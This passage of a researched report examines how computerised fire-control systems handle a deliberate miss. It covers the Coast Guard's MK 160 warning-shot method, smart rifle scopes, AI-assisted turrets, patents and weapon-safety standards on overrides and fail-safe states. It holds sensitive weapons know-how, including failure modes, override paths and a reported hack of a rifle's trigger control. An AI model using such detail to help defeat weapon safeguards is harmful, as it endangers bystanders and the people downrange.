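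The designers dealt with this by having the MK 160 display a warning to the console operator if an explosive round is ready to fire while the system is set for warning or disabling fire. An explosive round can injure people on a boat without touching it, so an aim point that is safe for an inert round may be much too close for an explosive one. The gun also gives the first explosive round of every salvo a default fuze setting, whatever the operator has ordered. Aswegan and Rowland said this led crews to misuse that round in some situations.

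The gun and the MK 160 each have their own limits on where the gun can point and fire, and either set can block a shot. As a hypothetical example, if each set independently fails to stop one dangerous shot in 100, only one in 10,000 gets past both. More would get past if both sets contained the same mistake. Having two sets also blocks more safe shots. If each wrongly blocks one in 100, together they block almost two. These limits protect the cutter from its own gun, but they don't protect a boat that the captain means only to warn, because the gun has to be able to point toward it.

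The gun doesn't point itself while it is out of contact with the MK 160, so after a long loss of contact it needs the operator's approval to follow the MK 160 again. Without this step, the gun could move suddenly, which Aswegan and Rowland called "technically correct" but still chose to prevent. The computer also warns the operator if the gun has gone from loaded to unloaded during the interruption.

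People at different stations also have to understand each other. The Coast Guard decided to post a gunner at the gun's own control panel, which uses the Swedish manufacturer's terms. On that panel, "unsafe" is a verb for an action the operator takes before firing, but an American sailor might read it as a warning about the gun's condition. The designers adopted most of the Swedish terms on the MK 160 console so that both operators would use the same words. The exception was direction, which the gun measures up to 180 degrees to either side and the console measures on a full circle of 360 degrees, so minus 90 on the gun is 270 on the console.

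### Recording what the operator saw and did

A recorder built into the console captures the console's displays and the video from the optical sight, and the MK 160 separately records the digital data it exchanges with other equipment. Aswegan and Rowland wanted evidence of what the operator saw and did, because using the gun can have serious consequences.

Separate methods make these records more useful. Under the earlier practice, a recorded 20-mil correction could have been a deliberate miss or an adjustment for earlier rounds that had landed off target. When the operator selects warning fire and places an aim point ahead of the bow, the record shows the intention. If a warning shot hit someone, investigators could check whether the operator had chosen the wrong method, put the aim point too close or done everything correctly.

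### Tests and later use

The 2011 presentation is a reliable source for why the designers changed the system, and anyone can check their geometry. But it comes from the people who built the system and reports no results from operators using it, so it is weak evidence of how well the changes work.

The Coast Guard considered 19 capabilities essential to the National Security Cutter's missions, including warning shots and disabling fire. *National Security Cutter* (2016), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists both as "Fully Met", based on trials aboard the first cutter, Bertholf. Those trials ran from 20 January to 27 February 2009, according to Navy NewsStand's *Naval Surface Warfare Center Helps Make Coast Guard History* (2009). The ship's project officer called them highly successful, partly because they had identified shortfalls in all the major combat systems.

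The rating shows that Bertholf could deliver warning shots and disabling fire under trial conditions. GAO doesn't give the number of rounds, the ranges or how far the warning shots landed from their aim points, so the rating can't show how often a crew would get a warning shot right.

During operational testing that ended in April 2014, the 57-millimetre gun misfired and disrupted a test. A separate display, which shows commanders the positions of nearby vessels and aircraft, failed while the gun was firing. The Coast Guard fixed the gun, but the display problem returned during trials on another cutter, Waesche, in August 2015. *Coast Guard Cutter Waesche Completes Combat System Ship Qualification Trials* (2015), the Coast Guard's account of those trials, describes live fire at targets, including fast, manoeuvring ones, but does not mention warning shots.

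The U.S. Navy's *Coast Guard Weapons* (2020), a budget document, still requires the MK 160 to be capable of warning shots and disabling fire on both these cutters and the newer Offshore Patrol Cutters.

On 19 April 2026, the Navy destroyer USS Spruance used a related system when it intercepted the Touska, an Iranian-flagged cargo ship, while enforcing a US blockade. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel Attempting to Enter Iranian Port, Violate Blockade* (2026) reports that the destroyer told the crew to evacuate the engine room before firing into it. In a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), General Dan Caine said that the destroyer fired five warning shots, then disabled the engine with nine inert rounds from its five-inch gun. He said the crew were safe.

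Watermolen confirms that the MK 160 also controls the five-inch guns on destroyers of this type. But neither official account mentions how the operators set their aim points, so it is unclear whether the destroyer had or used the MK 48's warning-fire method. The case does show why it matters where an offset is measured from. The Touska is 965 feet long, or about 320 yards, so a round offset 80 yards forward from its middle would have hit the ship about 80 yards behind the bow.

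Accurate disabling fire can still kill people in the part of the ship it hits, as a June 2026 case showed, although it didn't involve a naval gun. A US aircraft fired precision munitions into the engine room of the tanker Settebello, and Indian officials said three sailors died, according to Toropin's *Disabled oil tanker received dozens of warnings before US opened fire* (2026). Smaller Coast Guard vessels still use disabling fire. In October 2026, the crew of a cutter without the MK 48 used it to stop two suspected drug boats off Colombia, as Seapower's *Coast Guard Cutter Charles Sexton stops 2 suspected drug vessels at sea* (2026) reports.

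The MK 160 has also changed since 2011. Its developers now release software updates every quarter, according to Watermolen, and the software is now designed to limit a problem that could affect warning fire. A five-inch round that lands near a target creates radar clutter, which can disturb the system's track of the target. Warning shots land near the target by design, and the next aim point depends on that track, so one warning shot could make the next less accurate. The MK 48's recordings could show how close real warning shots have landed to the operators' aim points.

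## Rifles and gun turrets that time or steer the shot

An operator of the MK 48 can tell the computer that a shot should miss. Computerised fire control has since spread to rifles and small turrets, mainly because armed forces want a cheap way to shoot down drones. One way to judge how much control these weapons leave their operators is to ask what happens when an operator wants to miss, hold fire, or fire at something the system hasn't locked. Manuals, patents and demonstrations explain how the systems work, but none describes a shooter trying to miss, so most of the answers are deductions.

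### TrackingPoint's guided trigger

In May 2013, the Texas company TrackingPoint began shipping a hunting rifle with trigger gating, priced at about $25,000. Its founder had the idea after twice missing a gazelle at 300 yards. In Scientific American's *Now you're a sharpshooter*, a reporter with almost no experience of guns describes firing one. She placed a dot in the scope over the target and pressed a button next to the trigger to lock that spot, which the company calls "tagging" it. Crosshairs then appeared. She held the trigger back while she moved the crosshairs toward the tag, and the rifle fired when they met. She hit a target 750 yards away on her first try.

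If a shooter tags a person and then aims to one side, the rifle will not fire. According to TrackingPoint's *Owner's Manual M300*, which covers a later model, the shooter can set how close the aim must be, from 0.1 to 4 minutes of angle (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree). The widest setting spans only about 4 inches at 100 yards. A warning shot aimed 2 yards to the side would be about 17 times that distance from the tag, so the rifle would not fire however long the shooter held the trigger.

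If the shooter swings the rifle across the person while holding the trigger, the shot will probably hit them. The manual describes a "Closest Approach" rule, under which the rifle holds fire while the aim is moving toward the tag and fires when the aim is closest to the centre. This helps a hunter with unsteady hands, but not someone who is swinging the muzzle toward open ground.

The tag marks a point in the picture, and the manual tells the shooter to put it where the bullet should land. A shooter could presumably miss a person on purpose by tagging a fence post next to them. But the manual warns that the tracker loses targets that pass behind brush, and that in a herd the tag may jump from one animal to another. If the tag jumped from the post to the person, the rifle would time the shot to hit the person.

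Holding fire is simpler. In the modes for stationary and moving targets, the shooter can cancel the shot and clear the tag by releasing the trigger at any time before the rifle fires. A third mode, Auto-Acquire, keeps the tag for follow-up shots, so the next full trigger pull calls for another shot at the same spot unless the shooter has pressed a button to clear the tag.

The first rifles had separate controls for locking and firing. DSIAC's *TrackingPoint's New 300BLK and Para-rescue DMR SR-25 Rifles* (2017) reports that an update allowed shooters to tag with the trigger. On the M300, a partial squeeze steadies the image, a full squeeze places the tag, and holding the trigger down calls for the shot. The manual tells shooters not to squeeze quickly, because they might tag something by accident. Combining the controls saves time, but the shooter then selects a target and consents to the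 shot with a single movement, which frightened people tend to make quickly.

To fire at something without locking it, the shooter has to turn the gating off. According to the manual, the scope always starts in "Suppressive" mode, which is ready within two seconds of switching on and does not affect the trigger. A button steps through the four standard modes. If they follow the order the manual lists them in, going from the stationary-target mode back to free fire takes three presses. The shooter can also switch the scope off by holding the power button for three seconds, after which the rifle fires like any other. Irving (2014) contrasted the company's long-range rifle, which delayed the shot until it was aligned, with a new semi-automatic model that had a free-fire mode.

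Talon Precision Optics describes another setting, in which the scope corrects the crosshairs for range and conditions but doesn't block the trigger. This is probably the rifle's best setting for a warning shot, because it shows shooters where the bullet will go and lets them fire wherever they choose.

TrackingPoint's designers chose to let the rifle fire without power. The manual warns that the guided trigger "is NOT a Safety" and that the rifle will fire when switched off if someone pulls the trigger. A shooter who relied on the gating to prevent careless shots would lose that protection when the battery died.

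*Trigger assembly and system including a blocking mechanism* (Lupher, Bailey and Reimers, 2017), the company's patent, describes a version of the block that the user can't overpower by pulling the trigger harder while the scope is on. The patent also proposes blocking the shot when something comes between the muzzle and the target, which few shooters would want to override. But if the scope blocks a shot by mistake, the shooter has to find the mode or power button before firing.

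Two security researchers provided independent evidence about who can control the trigger when they broke into the rifle's software. Guns & Ammo reports that they could stop the rifle from firing or program it to malfunction at a chosen time or place. They could not make it fire by itself, because it still needed someone to pull the trigger, so the shooter kept the power to hold fire.

### SMASH

The US armed forces are buying SMASH, a sight made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter that fits onto ordinary rifles. *AUSA 2023* (Wasserbly, 2023) reports that its software finds possible targets in the sight's field of view and draws a box around each one. The shooter locks onto a target with a switch on the front of the rifle, and the rifle then fires only when it is aimed to hit, allowing for any movement of the target.

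Task & Purpose's *The Army is officially adopting a 'guaranteed hit' smart scope* quotes Smart Shooter's head of US operations as saying that the round won't release without a "100% solution". This is a condition for firing, not a hit rate. A drone can turn after the bullet leaves the barrel, so even a perfect prediction at the moment of firing can't guarantee a hit.

US use has grown quickly. *U.S. Army deploys cutting-edge $13M smart rifle scopes* (Baehr, 2025) reports that a soldier from the 2nd Cavalry Regiment fired at drones with a SMASH sight during an exercise in Germany on 6 June 2025, a month after the Army awarded a $13 million contract. A company announcement, *Smart Shooter Receives Follow-on U.S. Marine Corps Contract for SMASH 2000LE* (sUAS News, 2026), lists four more US contracts from March to June 2026, the largest of which was worth $10.7 million and came from the Army.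 In October, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which buys counter-drone equipment for the Pentagon, signed a contract for orders of up to $150 million (Swagath, 2026, *Smart Shooter secures counter-UAS contract from JIATF-401*). These sales show that the armed forces want the sight, but they do not show how it treats a deliberate miss.

With the trigger block active, the weapon should behave like TrackingPoint's rifle. A soldier who locks a target and aims beside it cannot fire, while holding the trigger and sweeping the muzzle across the target produces a hit. The soldier may not be able to lock a fence post, though, because the software limits the choice to objects it has found.

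Some SMASH sights may not block the trigger at all. TWZ's *Marines Testing Counter-Drone Rifle Aiming System With Automatically Moving Stock* says this depends on how the system is configured on a particular gun. Without the block, the sight is only advisory, and the soldier can deliberately fire off target. Two soldiers with the same sight could therefore have different degrees of control over their shots, which their training would need to cover.

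It is less clear how a soldier returns to ordinary fire with SMASH than with TrackingPoint's rifle. Task & Purpose says the soldier engages the fire control function in a separate step after the lock. It also cites a specification sheet that gives a number of "SMASH-assisted shots", which implies that unassisted shots are possible. But neither Task & Purpose nor Wasserbly explains which control the soldier uses, how long the change takes, or what the trigger does when the battery runs out.

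Accounts of the trigger also differ. An Army photo caption in Baehr's article says the sight's lock-on functions "fire automatically" at targets. If the soldier has to keep the trigger pulled, as on TrackingPoint's rifle, letting go should cancel the shot, but if the rifle can fire by itself after a lock, the soldier would need another way to cancel it.

Gating makes sense for its main purpose, shooting down drones. A drone has nobody aboard to warn, and withholding poor shots saves ammunition and reduces stray bullets. But the sight is mounted on a standard-issue rifle, and soldiers may have to use the same rifle an hour later at a checkpoint, where they might need to fire a warning shot.

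### Rifles that move their own aim

ZeroMark, a New York company founded in 2022, sells a motorised rifle stock that changes where the barrel points. Marines in Hawaii tried it in 2024. According to TWZ, ZeroMark's chief executive, Joel Anderson, said that if the shooter points in the general direction of a drone, "the system does the rest".

Anderson sounded more cautious at a demonstration in Virginia, where he said users "still need to be aiming as if the system wasn't there", according to Axios' *ZeroMark shows off counter-drone gun gear*. Axios adds that the equipment doesn't interfere with the trigger, and that users turned on the assistance by pressing a small pad near the muzzle. Some of the shots missed, and novices needed time to learn.

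Because the system doesn't interfere with the trigger, it does well on two parts of the test. The shooter can hold fire by not pulling the trigger, and can fire at an object the system hasn't locked without waiting for the system to allow the shot. But the trigger controls only when the bullet leaves. If the shooter wants to miss, the stock may still have moved the barrel onto the target by the time the gun fires.

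A shooter firing a warning shot usually aims to one side of the target, and a system that helps people hit targets will tend to correct that aim as if it were an error.

ZeroMark says its system makes hitting a small drone at 200 yards as easy as hitting a circle 60 feet across. The edge of that circle is 10 yards from its centre, or 50 mils at that range. Taken literally, this means the system could turn a shot aimed 10 yards wide into a hit. A warning shot aimed 5 yards from a person at the same range would fall well inside the circle.

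This is a sales comparison, not a measurement. The stock can move only a limited distance, which neither TWZ nor Axios specifies. If the shooter deliberately aimed too far off target for the stock to correct, the shot would still miss, but by less than intended, as with the partial blending of human and machine commands described earlier.

The pad addresses the intent problem better than Anderson's statements do. If the shooter leaves the help off, the stock should not move the aim. This is a simple version of an explicit mode, although the shooter then loses help that could have made a warning shot safer. Axios doesn't say whether the help stays on after one press or only while the user keeps pressing, which matters if a startled shooter forgets about the pad. A power failure could also leave the barrel pointing slightly away from where the shooter expects, and Axios doesn't say where the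 stock would come to rest.

ZeroMark says it is focusing on drones for now but could adapt the system to other targets. An unwanted correction matters much more if the target is a person.

An earlier US Army project, AimLock, began in 2012 with technology originally intended for hunting. It moves the whole weapon inside an outer frame to keep the barrel on the target, correcting for movement by the shooter, the target and any vehicle the shooter is riding in. A person pulls the trigger, but the Army says AimLock "largely takes the Soldier out of the loop" because a computer provides the fire control.

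The Army wanted the technology to "translate a shooter's intent into perfect execution every time". This would solve the intent problem only if the shooter always intended to hit the target. If the shooter pushes the barrel to one side to fire a warning shot, AimLock's corrections would probably bring it back onto the target. The Army's description mentions no way to aim away from a locked target or to switch the steering off.

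It does say that the Coast Guard was looking at versions for boats, and its crews would need such a control for warning shots.

A failure of this kind is also harder to recover from than a blocked trigger. When a gated rifle blocks a warning shot, the soldier notices that it hasn't fired and can shout, change modes or wait, whereas when a steered rifle turns the warning into a hit, the soldier finds out only after someone has been shot. A blocked shot usually leaves time for another decision, though it can still lead to deaths, for instance when soldiers need covering fire or when a warning would have stopped a driver whom they later have to shoot.

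### Turrets that wait for approval

The experimental turret that a reporter tried at Aberdeen in 2020 used ATLAS, the Army's Advanced Targeting & Lethality Aided System, to find targets. The turret aimed itself when the operator tapped a target and needed another press to fire. Breaking Defense reports that 44 soldiers had tried it since August 2020, all without live ammunition, because the Army wanted their opinions of the screen before it tested the gun.

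The screen offered different kinds of fire against infantry, vehicles, buildings and helicopters. All of these options were for destroying the target, and the report mentions none for firing near it. If an operator wanted only to warn a truck driver, tapping the truck would still aim the gun at it. The operator might have been able to aim by hand instead, but the report doesn't describe this.

The Army also hoped that one person could do the work of both commander and gunner. The reporter doubted this was wise, because modern networks bring in so much other information that a crew may need someone just to make sense of it. Losing the second person also removes someone who might notice that the operator has tapped the wrong target. Work on vehicle guns has continued since. In June 2026, *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones* (Sampson, 2026) reported a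 successful Army test of software for hitting drones while both the vehicle and the drone are moving.

Bullfrog, a turret made by Allen Control Systems of Austin, Texas, aims a machine gun at drones. The Army and Navy were already using it when the Marine Corps chose it in July 2026, according to Sampson (2026) in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*. The Marines plan to add it to two light vehicles that now rely mostly on electronic warfare to stop drones. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* puts the first contract at $6.2 million and describes a turret that finds, identifies and tracks a target before asking an operator for approval to fire.

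In *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, 2025), the company says that humans remain in full control because the turret automates only the aiming. But an operator needs to control the aim to miss deliberately. The operator can approve a shot at the target or decline it, and neither Mathews nor TechSpot mentions a way to place a shot nearby.

Allen Control Systems claims that its Bullfrog turret has a pointing accuracy of better than one minute of angle, or about 23 centimetres at 800 metres, according to Sengupta in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*. A turret that accurate could probably place a warning shot more precisely than most people could, if its operator had a way to request one.

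The missing option matters little against drones. But TechSpot reports that the company's footage shows the turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company responded that Bullfrog can identify and target people but can't engage them without human oversight, because it has "robust software protections". This addresses the fear that the turret will fire at someone without permission, but doesn't help an operator who wants to warn that person.

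Whether the operator can hold fire by doing nothing depends on which account of the turret is right. The Firearm Blog's *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* says the turret has autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but a person authorises every engagement. If so, the turret will not fire when the operator is too confused or distracted to respond, or is cut off from it. Sengupta instead calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop". If that means the operator only supervises, the turret could fire unless the operator stepped in quickly enough.

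The accounts also do not make clear how much a single approval covers. TechSpot says that a person authorises each shot, but also that the gun fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second. At that rate, an approval must cover at least a burst. An operator who changed their mind after half a second of firing would already have fired about seven rounds, and would need to know whether releasing the button stops the rest.

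### Two patented designs

Two designs in recent US patents give the operator very different degrees of authority. The patents describe these designs but don't show that they work or that anyone has built them.

*Weapon control system with integrated manual and assisted targeting* (2024) describes a weapon mount with two triggers. One fires the gun immediately. The other starts calculating an aim point and fires when the gun's aim is close enough to it. A gunner who has pressed the assisted trigger and no longer wants to wait can still fire with the manual one, which addresses the problem of a gate that won't release the shot. A related patent, *Dual trigger weapon control system with integrated manual and assisted targeting* (2026), followed on 3 March.

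*Weapon control system with integrated manual and assisted targeting* (2024) contrasts this with an unnamed earlier rifle sight that had only one trigger, so its operator had to disable the system before firing normally. With two triggers, the gunner chooses between assisted and ordinary fire at the moment of firing and doesn't have to remember which mode is on. On a mount that doesn't steer, this meets all three parts of the test. A gunner who wants to miss can aim to one side and pull the manual trigger.

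The inventors instead wanted gunners to be able to correct the aim by hand when the computer's solution was wrong and the rounds were missing. As a result, the design protects the gunner's control over timing better than control over direction. The 2024 patent also allows the target tracker to steer the mount so that the gun stays on the target. A gunner who then pulled the manual trigger for a warning shot would fire immediately into the target. To allow a warning shot, the mount would also need a way to release the barrel from the tracker's control.

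The 2024 patent includes versions in which both triggers, including the manual one, are electronic. A mechanical trigger could keep working after an electrical failure that disabled an electronic one. The patent's first claim specifies a "manual trigger". The first claim of the 2026 patent specifies only "a first trigger", although its summary still describes that trigger as fully manual.

The 2024 patent also cites Army research in which a trained sniper had a 53% chance of hitting a person-sized target at 500 metres. A computer that calculated the correct aim raised this to 89%. Such a computer can show the shooter where to aim, so much of the benefit at that range doesn't require a machine that times or steers the shot.

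The inventors respond that advice comes too late on a moving vehicle, where the aim changes faster than a gunner can react. They cite Navy tests in which a stabilised mount raised the chance of hitting a vehicle-sized target at 600 metres from 5% to 70%. But stabilising a gun is different from steering it toward a locked target, which can prevent a deliberate miss. A mount that cancels a boat's rocking can keep the gun pointing wherever the gunner has aimed it, so it can make a deliberate miss, such as a shot into the water ahead of another boat, more accurate.

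*Systems and methods for restricting a firearm to less lethal shooting* (2026), granted on 3 February 2026, takes authority away from the shooter for a humane reason. The system locks onto a person, draws a "safety line" at or below a set percentage of their height, and marks one or more areas below the line. It lets the gun fire only when the bullet will land in one of those areas. (Other proposals would have weapons block unlawful targets altogether.)

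Under the first claim, the permitted areas are on the locked target, so the system would block a shot aimed at the ground beside the person. A shooter who wanted only to frighten someone would have to either hit them in the leg or not fire. The claim includes no override, which a shooter defending someone from an attacker might also need, to do more harm than a shot to the permitted areas would.

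The safety line could also end up in the wrong place. Suppose, for illustration, that the system sets it at 40% of the target's height. On a standing person 1.8 metres tall, the line is 72 centimetres above the ground, across the thighs. If a wall hides the lower half of the body, the software might treat the top of the wall, at 90 centimetres, as the bottom of the target. It would then draw the line at 126 centimetres, with the person's abdomen below it. A good design would allow for hidden legs, but the first claim doesn't require this.

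### How each design treats a deliberate miss

The table assumes that the operator has locked a target and wants to fire near it without hitting it.

| System | Machine's role | Likely result | Way to override | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrackingPoint | Times the shot | No shot, or a hit if the aim crosses the tag | Let go of the trigger to cancel; use free-fire mode or switch off to fire normally | Manual, patent, reporter's trial |
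| SMASH | Shows the aim; on some rifles, times the shot | With trigger blocking, no shot or a hit if the aim crosses the target; otherwise a miss | Unassisted fire seems possible, but the method is unclear | Maker's claims, press reports |
| ZeroMark | Steers the aim | Possibly a hit | Leave the help switched off | Maker's claims, demonstration |
| AimLock | Steers the barrel | Probably a hit | Hold fire; no known way to aim off | Army description |
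| ATLAS turret | Finds targets, aims, selects ammunition | A shot at the target, or none | Hold fire; manual aiming unclear | Reporter's trial without firing |
| Bullfrog | Finds, tracks and aims | A shot at the target, or none | Decline approval; accounts differ on whether inaction holds fire | Maker's claims, press reports |
| Two-trigger mount | Times assisted shots; may steer | A miss with the manual trigger, unless the mount is steering | Manual trigger | Patents |
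| Less-lethal limiter | Blocks all but low hits | No shot | None in the first claim | Patent |

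## Override controls and fail-safe behaviour in weapon safety standards

The makers of these rifles and turrets rarely explain what happens when a battery dies, a link drops or an operator changes their mind, but weapon safety engineers have written rules for such events. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) sets out how a US weapons programme must find and reduce hazards. For detail on software, it refers readers to the department's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) and to AOP-52, which NATO reissued as *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016).

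These texts often agree almost word for word. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a briefing on the standard, explains that the standard's software section draws on the other two texts, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The Pentagon has since amended the standard, and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the version of 27 September 2023 as current.

The rules also don't show how any particular weapon behaves. They don't cover hunting rifles, and a military programme can depart from a rule in the handbook if its safety analysts assess and record the extra risk (clause E.1.5.3).

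### When an unwanted hit counts as an accident

Clause 3.2.20 of the Department of Defense standard defines a mishap as an event that causes "unintentional death", injury or damage. If a cutter's captain means only to warn a boat but the cutter's gun kills people aboard it, that is a mishap even if every component worked. The definition therefore covers the intent problem, provided that whoever lists the hazards thinks of warning shots.

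NATO gives a narrower example in clause 4.4, where firing a projectile is a safety-related event and firing it inadvertently is a hazard. Engineers who looked only for inadvertent firing would miss a warning shot that is fired when the operator wants but steered to the wrong place.

The standard grades each mishap by severity and probability. A mishap that could kill someone is "catastrophic". Its risk is High if it is likely to happen sometime in the life of a weapon, Serious if it is unlikely but possible, and still Medium if the chance is below about one in a million. Only removing the hazard eliminates the risk, and under clause 4.3.3, training and warnings do not count as removing it.

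Clause 4.3.4 ranks the remedies for a hazard. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design, followed by changing the design to reduce the risk, adding protective features, adding warning devices and, last, relying on signs, procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on these last measures alone when a mishap could kill. Before the MK 48, a cutter's crew had only a procedure, in which the operator entered a correction by hand. The MK 48's separate warning-fire method is a design change, and its alert about explosive rounds is a warning device. By the same ranking, training soldiers to switch off aim steering before a warning shot is weak protection.

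Some risk always remains, and clause 4.3.7 requires an authorised official to accept it before the programme exposes anyone to it. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the weapon's users must also agree. Engineers have to consider the public when they identify hazards, but nobody has to agree to the risk on behalf of the people downrange.

Past data can't show how often software will fail, so the standard also grades software by how much it controls and whether anyone can step in (clause 4.4.1). The top category covers software that acts without leaving any chance of a planned, safe intervention. The next leaves time for an independent safety mechanism or an operator to act. In a lower category, someone or something else must complete the command, and there are also independent safeguards. If a mishap could kill someone, software in the top two categories needs in-depth safety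 testing and analysis down to the code.

A motorised stock that moves the barrel just before the shot would probably belong in the top category, because the shooter has no time to notice and stop it. A turret that fires only after a button press might fall into a lower category for firing, but its aiming software could still need the higher one, because approving a shot doesn't correct its aim. The standard calls its second category "semi-autonomous", a term the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses differently.

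### Starting, cancelling and knowing the mode

The table lists the software rules that bear most directly on an operator's intent.

| Rule | NATO clause | Department of Defense handbook clause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a hazardous function takes at least two separate actions | 4.7.4 | E.9.3 |
| One action cancels it and returns the system to a safe state | 4.7.3 | E.9.2 |
| The system never changes to a different safety-related mode without telling the operator | 4.7.2 | E.9.1.1 |
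| The system starts in a safe state and stays in one during power faults | 4.1.21, 4.1.23 | E.4.1, E.4.2 |
| Other software cannot interfere with the safety kernel, a protected core that enforces safety limits | 4.5.5 | E.7.5 |

Requiring two actions protects against slips. If an operator makes each of two movements by accident once in 1,000 engagements, and the accidents are independent, both happen together once in a million engagements. But the rule doesn't help an operator who has selected destructive fire while believing that the gun is set for a warning, because that operator will perform both actions on purpose.

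The actions also need to be separate. TrackingPoint's M300 uses the same trigger to lock and fire, so one startled squeeze could do both.

Starting a dangerous process requires actions by an operator, and the rule for cancelling deliberately makes stopping easier. In NATO's example, the operator must be able to end a missile launch with one action that also makes the missile safe. Pressing two keys at once counts as one action. If the operator couldn't react in time to prevent a mishap, the software must return to a safe state by itself and report what it has done.

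TrackingPoint's Auto-Acquire mode meets only half of this rule, because releasing the trigger cancels the shot but leaves the target selected. A turret that fires bursts raises a similar problem, because its cancel control has to stop the current burst as well as withdraw approval for the next one.

The ban on what NATO calls "silent mode changes" addresses the mistake that the two-action rule misses, because an operator who can see the current mode may notice that it is wrong. The same clause covers whether the system tells operators about invalid requests, instead of ignoring them or "mapping them silently to 'correct' values". An aim-steering system does something very similar when it treats a deliberate offset as an error. A warning shot is a valid request, so the clause may not strictly apply, but its reasoning still supports telling the operator about any change to their aim before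 the gun fires.

The rules on starting and cancelling distinguish only between firing and not firing, so a gun with no way to place a warning shot could satisfy them all. Testing might expose this gap. NATO requires tests that include operator errors (clause 4.12.10) and encourages testers to try unusual sequences of modes (clause 4.12.2), because a system can carry data from one mode into the next. On a gun like the MK 48, testers could switch from warning fire to disabling fire and back, then check that the aim point hasn't stayed on the boat's engine.

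Independence matters because a stop control that passes through the aiming software can fail with it. The Department of Defense handbook goes further for interlocks that protect maintenance workers, requiring that a computer not control any override of them (clause E.4.4). Carey's argument for a small, verified shutdown module, described earlier, leads to much the same design.

### What "safe" means for a weapon

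Most machines are safe when switched off. A weapon that won't fire protects bystanders but may leave its user defenceless. The Department of Defense handbook requires at least one safe state for each phase of a system's operation (clause E.3.1), so the safe state in storage can differ from the one in combat. The handbook also describes a Patriot missile battery that failed at Dhahran during the Persian Gulf War. The battery's tracking and guidance software had run for over 100 hours, although its developers had designed and tested it for no more than 24. Such a failure endangers the people the battery is meant to protect, even if it never fires at the wrong target.

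Under the Department of Defense standard, a function is safety-critical if either its incorrect operation or its "failure to operate" would directly cause a severe mishap (clause 3.2.32).

A known state can still be harmful. TrackingPoint's rifle, for example, still fires without power, which is safe for a soldier under attack but not for someone who relies on the scope to block careless shots.

Police pistols with electronic locks, or "smart guns", are meant to fire only for an authorised user, partly so that an attacker who grabs an officer's pistol can't use it. *Smart Gun Technology* (Hayes, 2016) lists considerations that the Department of Homeland Security developed with police agencies for future specifications. Reliability comes first. The pistol should fire as quickly as one without a lock, and designers must avoid power failure "at all costs".

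Fingerprint designs nevertheless stay locked until they recognise the user, so an officer cannot fire the pistol if the reader fails. Hayes describes an add-on trigger shield that opens with either a fingerprint or a code, but an officer in a struggle may not have time to enter the code.

Hayes writes that a device is only as reliable as its least reliable part. If every part has to work and the parts fail independently, the device is slightly less reliable than that. A pistol that fires 99.9% of the time, with a lock that releases 99% of the time, works 98.9% of the time.

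Designers can avoid most of that loss if a failed lock leaves the pistol able to fire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lock fails on one occasion in 100. Across a police force, officers need to fire 200 times, and attackers seize a pistol 10 times. If a failed lock blocks the trigger, officers can't fire on about two of the occasions when they need to. If it frees the trigger, officers can fire every time, and attackers can fire an average of 0.1 of the 10 pistols they seize. The lock still stops attackers from firing in 99% of seizures.

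The balance changes for a pistol kept in a drawer in a family home. Its owner may not touch it for years, so the lock's battery could run down unnoticed. If the lock is designed to unlock when it loses power, a child could then fire the gun.

### Battle short

A "battle short" control lets a crew keep equipment running when its protective interlocks would otherwise shut it down. *Battle Short Mode of Operation*, a training text for electronics technicians, describes a switch that keeps power flowing to an overheating computer. The crew risks ruining the computer because a shutdown during a fight could be worse. *TM 9-6115-668-13*, a generator manual, describes a similar switch, with a light that shows when the mode is active.

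Battle short lets a crew override a machine's safety features. The Department of Defense handbook generally forbids designs that let people bypass a detected danger, but makes an exception for battle short. Nobody should be able to activate it by accident or without authorisation (clause E.3.9), and engineers must identify and analyse the conditions that it can safely override (clause E.3.2).

A rifle's free-fire mode bypasses trigger gating, much as a battle short bypasses safety interlocks. This mode is much easier to justify than a switch that lets a crew bypass the limits protecting a ship from its own gun.

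Keeping an overheating computer running mainly endangers the equipment and the crew that chose to do so, while bypassing a firing limit can endanger people who had no part in the decision.

Guarding the control against accidental use makes it slower to operate. A soldier who needs covering fire can't spend several seconds finding a protected switch, and one who finds it may forget to switch back. When technicians bypass interlocks for tests or training, the handbook requires the console to show the bypass and the software to verify that the interlocks are working again before normal operation resumes (clause E.3.5). The patented two-trigger mount avoids the risk of forgetting to switch back.

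### Five faults on a rifle and a turret

The safest response to a fault depends on who would be harmed if that response were wrong. The table compares two responses to each of five faults. The rifle times its shots, and the turret aims itself but normally needs a remote operator's approval to fire.

| Fault | Possible response | Who bears the risk with the rifle | Who bears the risk with the turret |
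|---|---|---|---|
| Lost track | Drop the lock and hold fire | The shooter | The people the turret protects |
| Lost track | Keep predicting from the last known movement | Anyone near the predicted position | Anyone near the predicted position |
| Lost power | Block all fire | The shooter | The people the turret protects |
| Lost power | Allow fire by hand | Bystanders, if the shooter relied on the gate | The crew member who has to go to the turret |
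| Lost link | Hold fire | The shooter, if the scope can no longer release the trigger | The people the turret protects |
| Lost link | Carry on with the last order | People downrange, if the shooter can't cancel | People downrange, because the operator can't cancel |
| Sensors disagree | Hold fire and alert the operator | The shooter | The people the turret protects |
| Sensors disagree | Trust one sensor | Anyone near where the round really goes | Anyone near where the round really goes |
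| Operator silent | Hold fire | The shooter and nearby comrades | The people the turret protects |
| Operator silent | Treat silence as consent | Anyone the system has wrongly selected | Anyone the system has wrongly selected |

Under clause 4.8.4, NATO requires time-critical software to check that its data is still valid. Suppose a system loses track of a person walking at 1.5 metres a second and keeps predicting their position for two seconds. If the person stopped as soon as the track was lost, the prediction is 3 metres too far ahead, and a warning shot meant to pass 3 metres behind them would arrive where they are standing. Brief prediction makes sense when a drone passes behind a tree, but a warning shot requires up-to-date tracking data.

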